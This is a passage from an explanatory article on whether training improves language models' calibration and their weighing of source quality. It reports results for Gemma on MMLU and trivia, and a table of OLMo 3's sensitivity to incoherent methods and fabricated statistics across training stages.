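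Only part of the gain carried over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the training also changed the format of the answers. The control doesn't help much because Cacioli's scoring program could parse only 66 of its 498 answers. On trivia, accuracy stayed 7.5 percentage points below its original level, so the training improved Gemma's ratings but made its answers worse. The result comes from a single training run on one small model and needs replication.

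### Training and the weighing of evidence

A more direct way to test whether training improves how a model weighs evidence is to compare how it treats good and bad sources at different stages of training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this for OLMo 3, an open model, with about 7,680 trials per stage. The scores measure how well the model distinguished sources with coherent methods from those with incoherent ones, and sources with plausible statistics from those with fabricated ones. A score of zero means the model did not distinguish between them.

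| Stage of training | Method | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preferences | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, first version | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, second version | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The reinforcement learning here rewarded answers that a program could check. The model became more sensitive to bad methods, even though no reward concerned its confidence. The training stages also used different data, so the reward may not have caused the change. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics hardly improved. An incoherent method is visible in the text, but a made-up figure can look just like a real one.

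Rewarding correct answers could in principle teach a model to weigh its sources, if the training questions come with sources of varying quality and the model has to discount the bad ones to answer correctly. A calibration reward would then reward it for accurately reporting how much doubt remains. Damani and colleagues came close to this design, but they varied whether the relevant paragraphs were present, not whether they were true.
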